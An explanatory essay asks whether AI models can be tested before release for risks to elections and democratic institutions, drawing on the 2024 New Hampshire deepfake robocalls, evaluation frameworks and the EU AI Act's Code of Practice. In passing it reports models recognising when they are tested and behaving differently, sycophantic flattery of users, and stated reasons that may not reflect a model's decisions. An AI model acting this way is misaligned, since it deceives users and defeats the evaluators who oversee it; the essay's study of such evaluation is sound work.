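# Can an AI model be evaluated for risk to democratic institutions before deployment?

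## What counts as a risk to democratic institutions, and what it means to evaluate a model

Companies that build general-purpose AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some regulators and researchers want the tests to also cover whether a model could damage elections, public debate or citizens' power to hold a government to account. Whether that is feasible depends on what the damage would consist of, and on how much of it comes from the model rather than from the people who use it. Both questions come up in a small case from 2024.

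On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to "save" their vote for November. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the US telecommunications regulator fined the organiser $6 million, gives the details. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and worked in "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. An acquaintance made the recording with software from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices. Kramer emailed the script at 8:57 on Saturday morning and had two versions of the audio by 10:13, for $150. He then gave a calling firm a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to display, as the caller's number, the phone of the treasurer of a committee that was campaigning for Biden. The firm placed 9,581 calls. (Some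 accounts give 25,000, which is roughly what Kramer ordered.)

Testing the voice software a month earlier could have shown that it imitates a famous politician well enough to fool people over the phone, that this takes about an hour and very little money, and whether the product blocked requests for a politician's voice. Those findings would have been useful, but no test of the software would have revealed the voter list, the borrowed phone number, the timing, or the false idea that a vote in January uses up a vote in November, which Kramer came up with himself. Most of the remedies were also outside the software. The phone company that first carried the calls paid $1 million and agreed to vet its customers more carefully.

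Hardly anyone was running such tests anyway. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 safety evaluations published up to mid-December 2023, about five weeks before the calls, and found four that dealt with audio output. They warn that one shortcut, transcribing the speech and running text tests on the transcript, misses the harm of imitating a particular person's voice. Kramer's script supports their point, because it reads as misleading but fairly ordinary campaign talk, and much of its force came from who seemed to be speaking.

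### Harm to a person, to an election, to an institution

"Democratic institutions" here means elections, legislatures, courts, government agencies and a free press, and the public debate that informs them. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes public services, social cohesion and economic conditions. That is reasonable for its purpose, but it makes almost any effect of AI an effect on democracy. Under the narrower definition, job losses count only if they weaken one of the institutions.

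In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues say that democratic institutions all process information in a loop. Citizens send in votes, comments, petitions and lawsuits. Officials turn these into decisions, then publish the decisions in a form that people can understand, contest and use the next time round. The researchers call a risk "sociopolitical" when it weakens a society's capacity to form shared judgements or to act on them through accountable institutions, and they describe seven ways AI could do this.

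The robocalls harmed individuals. The committee treasurer left dinner to deal with confused callers and spent all of the next day correcting the message. According to the League of Women Voters, the court in a civil suit found that Kramer had violated the Voting Rights Act and awarded damages to three voters.

Harm to the election is harder to determine. It would consist of people who stayed home because of the call. The FCC did not need to count them, because the caller ID law requires intent to defraud or cause harm, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A criminal jury later acquitted Kramer on all charges, as New Hampshire Public Radio reported in *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

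Lasting damage to an institution is a different kind of risk, and it can happen without anyone lying. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of an agency that invites public comments on a proposed rule. Officials have long treated a fluent, well-argued comment as a rough sign that somebody cared enough to write it. Once everyone uses AI to draft comments, fluency is no longer a sign of that, and the agency will misread the public from then on, even if every comment is honest and comes from a real person.

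The last two kinds of harm can be hard to tell apart soon after an event. George and Klaus cite Romania, where a court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after reports that Russia had swayed it, partly with the help of AI. The episode harmed that election. People can argue over whether it also did lasting damage to Romanian elections or whether the annulment protected them, and the answer may take years to emerge. George and Klaus also report the view that fears about AI in the 2024 elections were "overblown". Even if that is right, it is a judgement about individual elections, and slow damage could still be occurring across them.

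### What exactly gets tested

Six terms recur in this field, and people use them loosely. An invented example can help distinguish them, in which a consultant wants text messages that will persuade the other party's supporters not to vote.

The *model* is the trained network before anyone builds it into a product. The *system* is the product that users open, which combines the model with the company's instructions to it, filters, tools, an interface and perhaps a memory of earlier chats. The instructions may forbid help with voter suppression, and a filter may catch some attempts. *Deployment* is the release of the system to a particular set of users, and it covers who they are, how many there are and what they use the system for. An assistant that a company offers both to schools and to bulk-messaging firms is one system in two deployments.

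*Capability* is what the model can do when someone prompts or trains it to. In this case, it means whether the model can write messages that would actually keep people at home. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model that refuses the consultant may still be able to write the messages, so evaluators sometimes test a version without the refusal training. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of AI safety researchers, points out that even the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible.

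*Propensity* is what the model tends to do in ordinary use. It includes whether the model writes the messages when the consultant simply asks, and whether it discourages a voter who only wanted to know where the polling station is. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that more of a capability always helps performance, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model that refuses too little will write the consultant's messages, while one that refuses too much won't tell the voter when the polls close.

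*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines *affordances* as resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as internet access or permission to run code. A model's affordances depend on how it is deployed. The relevant ones for the consultant are a voter file, a list of phone numbers and the ability to send messages. With these, he could use the model to send ten thousand individually tailored messages in a morning, while the same model without them would only give him a draft to copy and paste.

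A *pre-deployment evaluation* is any test of a model or system before its release, and it can test some of these better than others. Capability is probably the easiest to test. Propensity has become harder to test because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and may then behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that experts from over 30 countries advised on, concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly for this reason. A developer knows which affordances it has built in, but can only guess what other companies will connect the model to.

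### The three layers

The most common scheme for organising such tests comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind. They objected to judging an AI system safe only because its technical parts had passed tests. Safety engineers once assessed hazardous processes this way, checking each component for possible failures and adding up the results. The method suited closed industrial settings, but it does not suit systems in which software and people interact freely, because the danger there often arises from the interaction.

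So they proposed evaluating at three layers, each of which adds context to the one before. The *capability* layer covers the AI system and its technical components: outputs, training data, filters. The *human interaction* layer covers what happens to people who use the system or come across its output. The *systemic impact* layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment once use is widespread. (The name of the first layer is a little unfortunate, since it also takes in things that count as propensities, such as how often a model repeats stereotypes.)

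Their example is misinformation. At the first layer, an evaluator can measure how often a system states falsehoods. Whether anyone believes them depends on who uses the system, the setting, and how clearly the product labels synthetic content. Whether public knowledge suffers depends on broader social conditions, such as what people expect of shared information and whether institutions check facts.

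For the robocalls, the first layer covers the quality of the imitation. For the second, researchers could play the recording to volunteers over the phone, then ask who they thought was speaking and whether they still meant to vote. The third covers turnout, trust in genuine campaign calls, and how quickly officials can reach voters with a correction. Researchers can evaluate the first two layers before release, but mostly not the third. Weidinger and colleagues accept that direct impacts may stay unknown until after deployment, though forecasts and experience with comparable technologies can give an early idea.

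The layers are not intended as a sequence, and the boundaries between them are gradual. For example, a tester who tries to trick a system into misbehaving is measuring capability, but the difficulty of doing so is also evidence of how hard a malicious user would find it.

Google DeepMind (2023) sorted existing evaluations and found that 85.6% assessed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The field has grown a great deal since then, but the imbalance seems to have lasted. In 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute still described the assessment of societal impacts as "greatly under-emphasized".

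Later researchers tend to borrow the scheme and develop one part of it. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) keeps all three layers but expands them for workplace AI agents, so the first now includes the agents' goals and surroundings. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses the scheme to argue that safety tests should consider who the user is. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), perhaps the most relevant to democracy, starts from the systemic layer and proposes measuring how vulnerable or resilient a society is, which no test of a model can do. For example, the same voice software would presumably do less damage in a state whose election officials can reach every voter within a day.

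### What a score would have to predict

Three measures come up repeatedly in proposals for testing models for democratic risk. Each is useful only so far as it predicts something outside the test:

- Persuasion: how far people's views or votes would move when they meet the system in ordinary life, among everything else they read and hear.
- Civic information quality, meaning how accurate, complete, current and balanced the answers on voting and politics are: how many people would end up misinformed, and act on it.
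- Concentration of power: whether someone with access to the system could gain control that voters, courts and rivals could no longer check.

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is said to measure. Rauh and colleagues give the example of Winogender and Winobias, two sets of sentences written to study how programs work out whom a pronoun refers to. Because the sentences pair genders with occupations, developers began to use them as a general measure of social bias, and the same narrow idea then spread to tests of image models. A model could do well on all of these tests and still be biased about religion, age or nationality.

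Something similar could easily happen with elections. Suppose one model answers 99 of 100 questions about how to vote correctly, but its single error is the registration deadline in a large state. Another gets 90 right and is wrong only about obscure local offices. The first model scores higher but might well keep more people from voting. Broader indices have a worse version of this problem. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a severity score for AI incidents that harm democracy but leave testing it against documented failures to future work, so it is hard to know yet what a high score means.

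*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and earlier models already make possible. The closest thing to a direct measurement is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the AI system, others attempt it without, and researchers compare the results. Developers have run such studies on planning biological attacks. Researchers can't have two groups of volunteers each try to swing an election, so they test parts of the task, such as writing a persuasive message.

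The marginal risk in the New Hampshire case is debatable. A human mimic could have recorded Kramer's script. Faking a caller's number is an old trick that Congress restricted in 2010, and the FCC thought the local number did much to make the calls believable. The voice software mainly made the recording faster and cheaper to produce. That may have been decisive if Kramer would not have looked for a mimic on a Saturday morning.

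The result of an evaluation also depends heavily on the baseline. If a developer compares each new model only with the last one, every release may look harmless even if five releases together add a great deal of risk. The Singapore AI Safety Institute puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a developer can nearly always argue that competitors will catch up and that holding a model back would only delay the harm by a few months. That may be true of a single release, but estimating the total risk requires a comparison with a world that has no such models.

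## The argument over whether the risk lies in the model or in its use

The New Hampshire robocalls worked mostly because of things outside the voice software. Some researchers think that this is true of nearly every way AI could damage democratic institutions, and that tests of models will therefore miss most of the danger. Others reply that training builds some causes of the damage into the model before anyone uses it, and that evaluators can test for those.

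*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a February 2026 preprint by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, makes the bluntest case against relying on model tests. It distinguishes a single toxic output, which is an alignment problem (a failure to train the model to behave as it should), from a million coherent submissions that all comply with the developer's policies but together swamp a government agency. Correcting any one of those submissions would not help. AI can break the link between what citizens send in and what officials decide even if every message is acceptable.

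### A million acceptable comments

Their main example is public comment on proposed regulations. In an invented case, an agency proposes to limit pesticide spraying near schools and gives the public sixty days to respond. Writing a useful comment used to take an evening, which unintentionally limited the number of comments to perhaps three thousand, few enough for the staff to read them all.

Suppose a parent tells an AI assistant two sentences about her daughter's asthma and gets a clear, accurate comment in under a minute. She agrees with every word and sends it to a government agency under her own name. A million other people do the same. In many settings, the agency is legally required to accept and process every comment it receives. At five minutes each, a million comments take about 83,000 hours to read, or roughly forty years of work for one official and most of a year for fifty.

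The agency has several ways to respond, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues find a problem with each. It can use AI to sort the comments, but any bias in the program affects who gets heard. It can try to screen out machine-written text, but detectors do badly on text that has been lightly edited, and a strict detector will reject comments that people wrote themselves. Or it can introduce complicated forms and paid fast tracks, which favour organisations with lawyers. Meanwhile, each sender has a reason to submit more comments to avoid being overlooked, and the channel gets slower for everyone.

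A pre-deployment evaluation would have found nothing wrong, because the tester would see a parent ask for help writing to a regulator and the model help her, as it should. The damage comes from the number of comments, which is not a property of the model.

The example has weak spots. A million sincere comments may not be a harm. An agency that hears from a million parents instead of three thousand has learned something, and part of its trouble is that it still reads comments one at a time. The researchers partly accept this. They say easier participation may also make new kinds of institution possible, and they recommend online platforms where people vote on one another's statements, as well as panels of randomly selected citizens. Flooding doesn't require AI either. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local offices so many public-records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had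 to divert substantial staff time from running elections. But with AI, a flood costs almost nothing to produce and every message can be different, so staff can't bundle the messages as they would form letters.

Who sends the comments also matters. In the February preprint, one citizen generates thousands of them. A tester can check for this by asking the model for 5,000 comments in the voices of different residents and seeing whether it complies. A determined person could still request them one by one, but a refusal would at least be informative. This test does not help with the case of the million parents, which involves no request that the model should refuse.

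### Seven failure modes

The March draft describes seven failure modes and sorts them by how they relate to alignment. Congested bureaucracy (the comment flood), epistemic flood and power concentration persist however well aligned the models are. Belief homogenisation, belief reinforcement and normative centralisation are side effects of the methods developers now use to align models. Current limits, such as the unreliability of models' stated reasoning, make unauditable authority worse.

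This sorting shows where better alignment would help, but not whether a test could warn of the harm, because a risk can be independent of alignment and still depend heavily on what the model can do. Comment floods, for instance, require good, cheap text, but almost every current model can produce it, so a test for this ability would no longer distinguish a dangerous release from a harmless one.

Epistemic flood is a similar imbalance in public debate: plausible text, audio and video have become easy to produce, but checking them is still slow. The draft's example is a fake video from March 2022 in which Ukraine's President Zelensky appeared to call for surrender. It was crude and quickly debunked, but the government still had to divert attention to refuting it in the first weeks of the invasion. Testers can check how realistic a system's fakes are and whether it refuses to impersonate politicians.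 Refusals would stop the most blatant cases, but not a large volume of inoffensive, plausible material, which also takes up fact-checkers' time. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) also raises the possibility that AI agents will absorb and repeat one another's reports until it is unclear which sources anyone could check a claim against. That would depend on how many agents there are and what they read.

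Power concentration is probably the slowest of the seven risks and may be the most serious. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour, military service and consent. Political scientists have found that states living mainly off oil revenue tend to be less accountable, since they need less from the public. If AI could replace clerks, analysts and eventually soldiers, other governments might also need less from their citizens, while depending more on the companies that supply the AI. Alignment doesn't prevent this, since an AI clerk that does its job perfectly replaces a human more easily. But the risk depends heavily on capability. A model that can't run a tax office without staff can't free a government from needing staff. Models probably haven't all reached that point, so a test could still distinguish between releases.

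Belief homogenisation starts in training. People rate a model's answers, and training favours those that score well, which tend to be uncontroversial. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite work by Padmakumar and He showing that models can imitate many styles but that their texts contain less varied ideas than human writing. The worry is mainly that people will describe public problems in fewer ways, and less that AI will convert everyone to one ideology.

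The February preprint connects this with a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, and a small calculation shows why it matters for testing. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because the mistakes mostly cancel out. Now suppose they all consult the same model, which is right 90% of the time, and vote as it suggests. Every voter has become much more accurate, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time. An accuracy test would rate this model as a clear improvement on the voters. (Real voters are never fully independent, since they follow the same news, so the actual loss would be smaller and could even be a gain.)

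A tester can measure how varied a model's answers are by asking it the same thing many times. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a story already contained the words "nurse and his partner", but the model sometimes changed the plot to make the nurse a woman. But such tests can't measure how many people get their opinions from the same few models. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that the effects of this reliance can also spread through social networks, even if most people in them don't let AI form their beliefs.

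Belief reinforcement, by contrast, seems to be a risk that lies in the model. A model that has learned to please will tend to agree with whoever is talking to it (*sycophancy*), and months of private agreement could harden people's opinions. Developers can test for this tendency and reduce it. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after widespread reports that it had become too flattering. According to the March draft, however, sycophancy becomes a problem for society only if memory and personalisation are widespread, AI assistants are replacing or supplementing sources that used to expose people to disagreement, and companies have more to gain from keeping users than from correcting them. These conditions concern products, habits and business models.

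The draft also concedes that recent fears about "filter bubbles" on social media were overstated, which is a good reason to be cautious about basing a forecast on a plausible mechanism. The February preprint acknowledges that it is hard to predict whether convergence or reinforcement will dominate. A tester could measure both tendencies in a model precisely and still not know whether the public will end up thinking more alike or less.

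Normative centralisation happens when governments buy a model and get the developer's values along with it. Developers write documents, sometimes called constitutions, that set out which topics a model may discuss and what it should refuse. An agency that uses the model for policy advice takes on those choices, although no voter approved them. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann count this as a result of alignment because the model is working as intended. LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), the Munich university's report on their prize-winning paper, warns that the methods that stop a model from helping to build bombs can also suppress legitimate questions about history and politics. Evaluators can test these defaults fairly easily by asking the model such questions. How much the defaults matter depends on which governments buy the model and whether those governments have the skill and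 the mandate to change them.

The remaining failure mode is unauditable authority, in which nobody can properly review decisions. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to decide benefit claims, and the AI rejects one. A court can make a human official testify about the reasons for a decision. A model can also give reasons, but they may not be the ones behind its decision. The system may also decide far more cases than anyone could check, and the company may keep its workings secret. Evaluators can test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, for example by changing a fact the model claims was decisive and seeing whether the decision changes. But the volume of cases and the secrecy depend on the office and the law. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) argues more generally that a well-aligned model can still do harm inside an institution with weak oversight.

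### The same email, for marketing or for fraud

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They say that, with a few exceptions, nobody can even ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their argument is about this missing context, while the position paper's is mainly about scale.

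They start with phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a link to a malicious website. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a page. Only the page is malicious, and the model never sees it, so they argue that the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They apply the same reasoning to disinformation, citing research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false material did. A propagandist could therefore use an honest model to summarise real news stories, and add the misleading context afterwards.

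*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that an attacker can divide a plan into steps that are each harmless on their own, so that the full plan exists only in the attacker's own code. Developers could give the model more information about its users to help it judge their intentions, but that would create new risks to personal data.

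The argument is good, but it fits some political cases better than others. It is weaker for the New Hampshire recording, because anyone making it had to supply both the president's voice and the script, so the input contained most of the relevant context. It is also weaker for AI agents that carry out a whole task. An agent that buys the voter list, writes the messages and sends them has much more context than a model that sees one email, although a careful attacker could split the work between several agents.

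The essay's title is also more sweeping than its contents. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to other failures, such as wrong answers to questions about elections, where they think studying models makes sense. They would keep *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, but they think testers should find out what new abilities attackers are gaining. They consider it pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. For disinformation, testers might try to build a bot that can hold a persuasive political conversation over a long period. Developers have little reason to try very hard at this because they might discover a danger they can't fix, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that outsiders lead the work.

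Their later writing applies the same main claim to policy. *AI as Normal Technology* counts concentration of power and democratic backsliding among the risks that arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests. It also argues that approaches that try to determine risks in advance are poorly suited to AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) favours a broad set of defences that includes alignment but centres on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

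### The case for testing models anyway

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply to two opposing views in their paper. One is that societies will adapt to AI without intervention, as they did to the printing press and the internet, by developing new norms, procedures and habits of trust. They answer that institutions may now have years to adapt rather than decades, and that AI may weaken the very institutions that need to adapt. The second claim is conditional, and there is still little evidence for it. In any case, if societies do adapt easily, there is less reason to worry about these risks, whether they lie in the model or in its use.

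The two versions of the paper differ on the other view, that sufficiently good alignment will prevent the harm. In February the researchers wrote that model-level safeguards could not adequately reduce these risks, which would persist even if someone solved alignment. By March they agreed that less sycophantic training would reduce belief reinforcement, that more faithful explanations would help auditors, and that refusals would block the crudest fakes. They still maintain, rightly, that even a perfectly aligned model makes it cheap to flood a comment system. But they now attribute three of the seven failure modes partly to how developers train models. If training contributes to a problem, different training may reduce it, and evaluators can test whether it has. The change makes the paper more convincing but weakens it as an argument against evaluating models.

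People can favour model-level testing without believing that alignment is enough, because capability is a precondition of harm. Weidinger and colleagues treat capability tests as necessary but insufficient. The tests are most informative when a model fails them. If a model can't sustain a persuasive conversation even after testers have tried hard to elicit one, nobody is going to run a mass campaign of such conversations with it, whatever the deployment. But many models passed the relevant thresholds long ago. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for tying systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models when many of the same types of risk are present in older ones. Under one reading it considers, the question is how much more likely or severe a particular harm becomes with the newer model. A developer can at least begin to answer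 this question about marginal risk by testing both models.

Another reason to evaluate a model before release is that some releases are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, see what people do with them, or close an abuser's account. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that reviewing an account's past activity is much easier than building safety into a model, and that closed models have a potential advantage here. The developer of an open-weight model loses that defence, so it has to learn anything that could change its decision to release before it publishes the weights.

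Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that restrictions gain little time because open-weight models follow so closely behind the best closed ones, and that society should focus on preparing. They also say that evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to get ready. So the two sides agree that the tests can be worth running, but disagree about what should follow from a bad result. Someone who wants to restrict models would delay the release, while Kapoor and Narayanan would rather use the time to warn the people who have to cope with the model. For an election, those people would include phone companies and local officials, and a few extra months could be quite valuable if polling day falls within them.

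The best argument for testing models, at least for risks to public debate, is that training fixes some of a model's dispositions, and every user then encounters the same ones. If a model's usual way of framing a tax question moves only one user in a thousand, and 100 million people ask about taxes, it moves 100,000 of them in the same direction. A thousand human advisers would have different biases, which would partly cancel out. This effect doesn't require misuse, so the argument about missing context hardly applies. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* makes the related point that when large populations rely on a few models, the training data and design choices behind those models gain disproportionate influence over what people collectively believe.

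Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues strengthen this argument, perhaps unintentionally. They point out that when a newspaper slants a story, its competitors can see the story and object, whereas conversations with AI are private. That makes a slant hard to notice after release. But before release, a tester can put the same question to the model thousands of times and examine every answer. Personalisation complicates this, since the product may behave differently once it has information about the user, but testers can also run these tests with invented user profiles.

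Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defences outside the model impose a great burden on the rest of society. If one company can prevent a problem by changing its model, that may be much cheaper than having every county election office prepare for it. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a direct reply to their essay, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful.

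That is sensible but doesn't say which measures belong where. A correction in a footnote to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggests one way to decide. They had originally listed sexual images made without consent as an exception to their argument, but a reader objected that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture consented. They agreed, and added that many developers refuse to generate any nudes, which they consider a worthwhile trade. So developers can build a refusal into a model, even when it lacks context, if refusing everyone would do little harm to legitimate users. Refusing to clone a sitting president's voice would inconvenience some satirists, but refusing to write persuasive political emails would hinder nearly every campaign, including honest ones.

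### What can be tested in a model

Both sides can accept a distinction between the conditions that a harm requires and the size of the harm once many people use the system. Evaluators can test many of the conditions in a model. The total effect depends on facts about use, as the pesticide example shows if one writes it out:

comments received = people with access × share who comment × comments per person

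An agency is in trouble when it receives more comments than it can read before the deadline. A test can show that the model cuts the time needed to write a comment from an evening to a minute, which suggests that a larger share of the people with access to it will comment, but not how much larger. The number of people with access depends on the deployment, and the number of comments the agency can read depends on its budget. Estimating whether the agency will be overwhelmed requires data about both, or a simulation of the institution, which the researchers propose.

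If a developer released the same model twice, once to a thousand people and once to a billion, how readily it clones a politician's voice, its tendency to agree with users and the variety of its arguments would be the same in both releases. Evaluators can measure these properties beforehand. But the length of the queue at a government agency and the number of voters who get their view of an issue from the same source would differ between the releases, and evaluators can't determine either by testing the model alone.

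## What the law and developers' own rules require before release

Evaluators can measure many of the conditions for democratic harm before a model is released, but whether they do depends on the law and developers' own commitments. The main law is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a term whose definition covers some threats to democracy much more clearly than others.

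### A risk that only the strongest models can pose

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) breaks the definition into three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the models. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact" capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

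The Act mentions democracy in its preamble, which guides how courts and officials read the law but creates no duties. *Recital 110* lists "negative effects on democratic processes" among the systemic risks, along with disinformation that threatens democratic values. It also shows that lawmakers knew much of the danger depends on deployment. It states that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and that they are also affected by access to tools, how the model is released and how easily safeguards can be removed.

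The first condition causes the trouble. Both a top model and a free model from two years ago can write a million different comments on a pesticide rule. On a literal reading, this risk isn't systemic because it isn't specific to the most advanced models, however badly the comments disrupt an agency. Which abilities are specific to those models also changes over time. Only the best models could once write fluent political text in twenty languages. As cheaper models caught up, more people became able to misuse that ability, but the legal case for calling it a systemic risk got weaker.

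There are still decent reasons for using a computing threshold. New abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, so testing those gives some warning about later models, and a small developer could hardly afford the full procedure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and may consider how many businesses and individuals use it. But it designates models one at a time, so the rules would still be hard to apply to a harm that fifty mediocre models cause together.

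Other parts of the Act apply to weaker models once someone builds them into a product, but they don't cover much election use either, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025). The Act bans some manipulative systems, but a regulator has to show significant harm and a direct causal link to the system. It classes a system as high-risk if somebody intends it to influence an election or people's votes, but intent is difficult to prove for software with many uses. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

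### From a list of risks to a decision

Developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models rather than systems, although signatories must account for the products that others can foreseeably build with the model.

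In a hypothetical case, a company wants to release a new chat model in March, and a large EU country holds an election in June.

The company first identifies risks. It lists what could go wrong, using examples in an appendix that include risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power, and then decides which of these are systemic. It must also add four risks to the list, regardless of its own view: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company can therefore conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of concentrating power, but it must still include harmful manipulation.

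For each risk on the final list, the company writes **scenarios** of how the harm might come about. For example, a party's consultants might use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations with undecided voters under false names. The Code lets the company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. The scenarios determine what the testers look for, so if nobody writes one about voters asking the model when the polls open, the assessment may never cover wrong answers.

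The next step is **evaluation**. The company collects information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, expert interviews and surveys of people the model might affect. It then tests the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, using methods that can include question sets, red teaming, simulations and studies with human participants. Testers must try at least as hard as the people in the scenario would. If the scenario involves a well-funded campaign, a few prompts from an inexperienced tester aren't enough, and the testers may need a version of the model without its refusal training. Testers also need enough time and suitable expertise. The Code gives three years of relevant work as one example of such expertise.

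Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. That is probably enough for question sets, but it is tight for a persuasion study, in which researchers have to recruit participants, expose them to the model and check weeks later whether any change in their opinions has lasted.

The company must normally also bring in independent evaluators. It can skip them if it can't find qualified ones, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To count as similarly safe, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, raise no materially different risk scenario and have no known feature that would increase the risk. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference, provided the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.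 Such a model is a weak baseline for manipulation, because it may never have been seriously tested for it.

The company then **estimates** the probability and severity of harm. It can give ranges in percentages and euros, or use words such as "moderate" or "probability: unlikely, impact: high". This flexibility is sensible because a precise probability that a chatbot will distort the June election would be mostly guesswork. But weeks of testing may then produce only a rating like "moderate", which an official would find hard to dispute.

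The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. For manipulation, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one its model hasn't reached, and leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment.

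The tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities", although a company may add risk estimates and other measures. So a company can put a model in the same tier whether it expects a thousand users or a billion, even though the recital lists reach as one of the two factors that increase the risk. For risks other than the four compulsory ones, a company can use another criterion if it finds tiers unsuitable. Concentration of power would often call for another criterion, because it depends heavily on who controls the model.

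Finally, the company **reports** to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Before release, it sends a Model Report that justifies the decision to release the model, gives test results with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and explains its assumptions about how people will use the model. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For the June election, one such condition might be a messaging platform offering the model to every political party. Monitoring continues after release, and a large change in how people use the model can trigger a new assessment.

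Developers don't have to wait for the AI Office to approve a model before releasing it. The public does not get the full report. Developers publish a summary only where needed to reduce the risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What counts as harmful manipulation

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model makes possible the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". This covers the use of persuasion, deception and personalised targeting on large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition singles out long conversations and cases where people don't know, or can't reasonably detect, that someone is influencing them. It adds that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

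The word "strategic" in the Code suggests that somebody, or perhaps the model, is pursuing an aim. That seems to exclude a model that flatters everyone, or one whose usual way of describing a tax question nudges millions of users in one direction, because neither has an obvious strategy. "Distortion" is presumably there to separate manipulation from honest argument, but the Code doesn't explain how to tell them apart. A test that measures only how far opinions moved can't tell them apart either, because accurate facts can change a voter's mind as well as a lie can.

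The New Hampshire robocalls would fit most of the definition, since Kramer deceived people who couldn't reasonably detect it. But it's debatable whether 9,581 calls reach a "large population", and a program that only produces voices might not count as a general-purpose model. A lobbyist who sends comments in the names of thousands of invented citizens could fall under deceiving high-stakes decision-makers. The definition clearly excludes the million parents who each send one sincere comment, an honest mistake about a registration deadline, and a government that uses AI to reduce the number of officials it needs.

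The European Partnership for Democracy, which works to support democracy and campaigned for stronger election rules in the Act, welcomed the mention of democratic processes in the Code but called the wording "too vague". It wants the Code to name specific threats:

- personalised messages and synthetic calls that discourage people from voting
- invented stories about candidates or voting procedures
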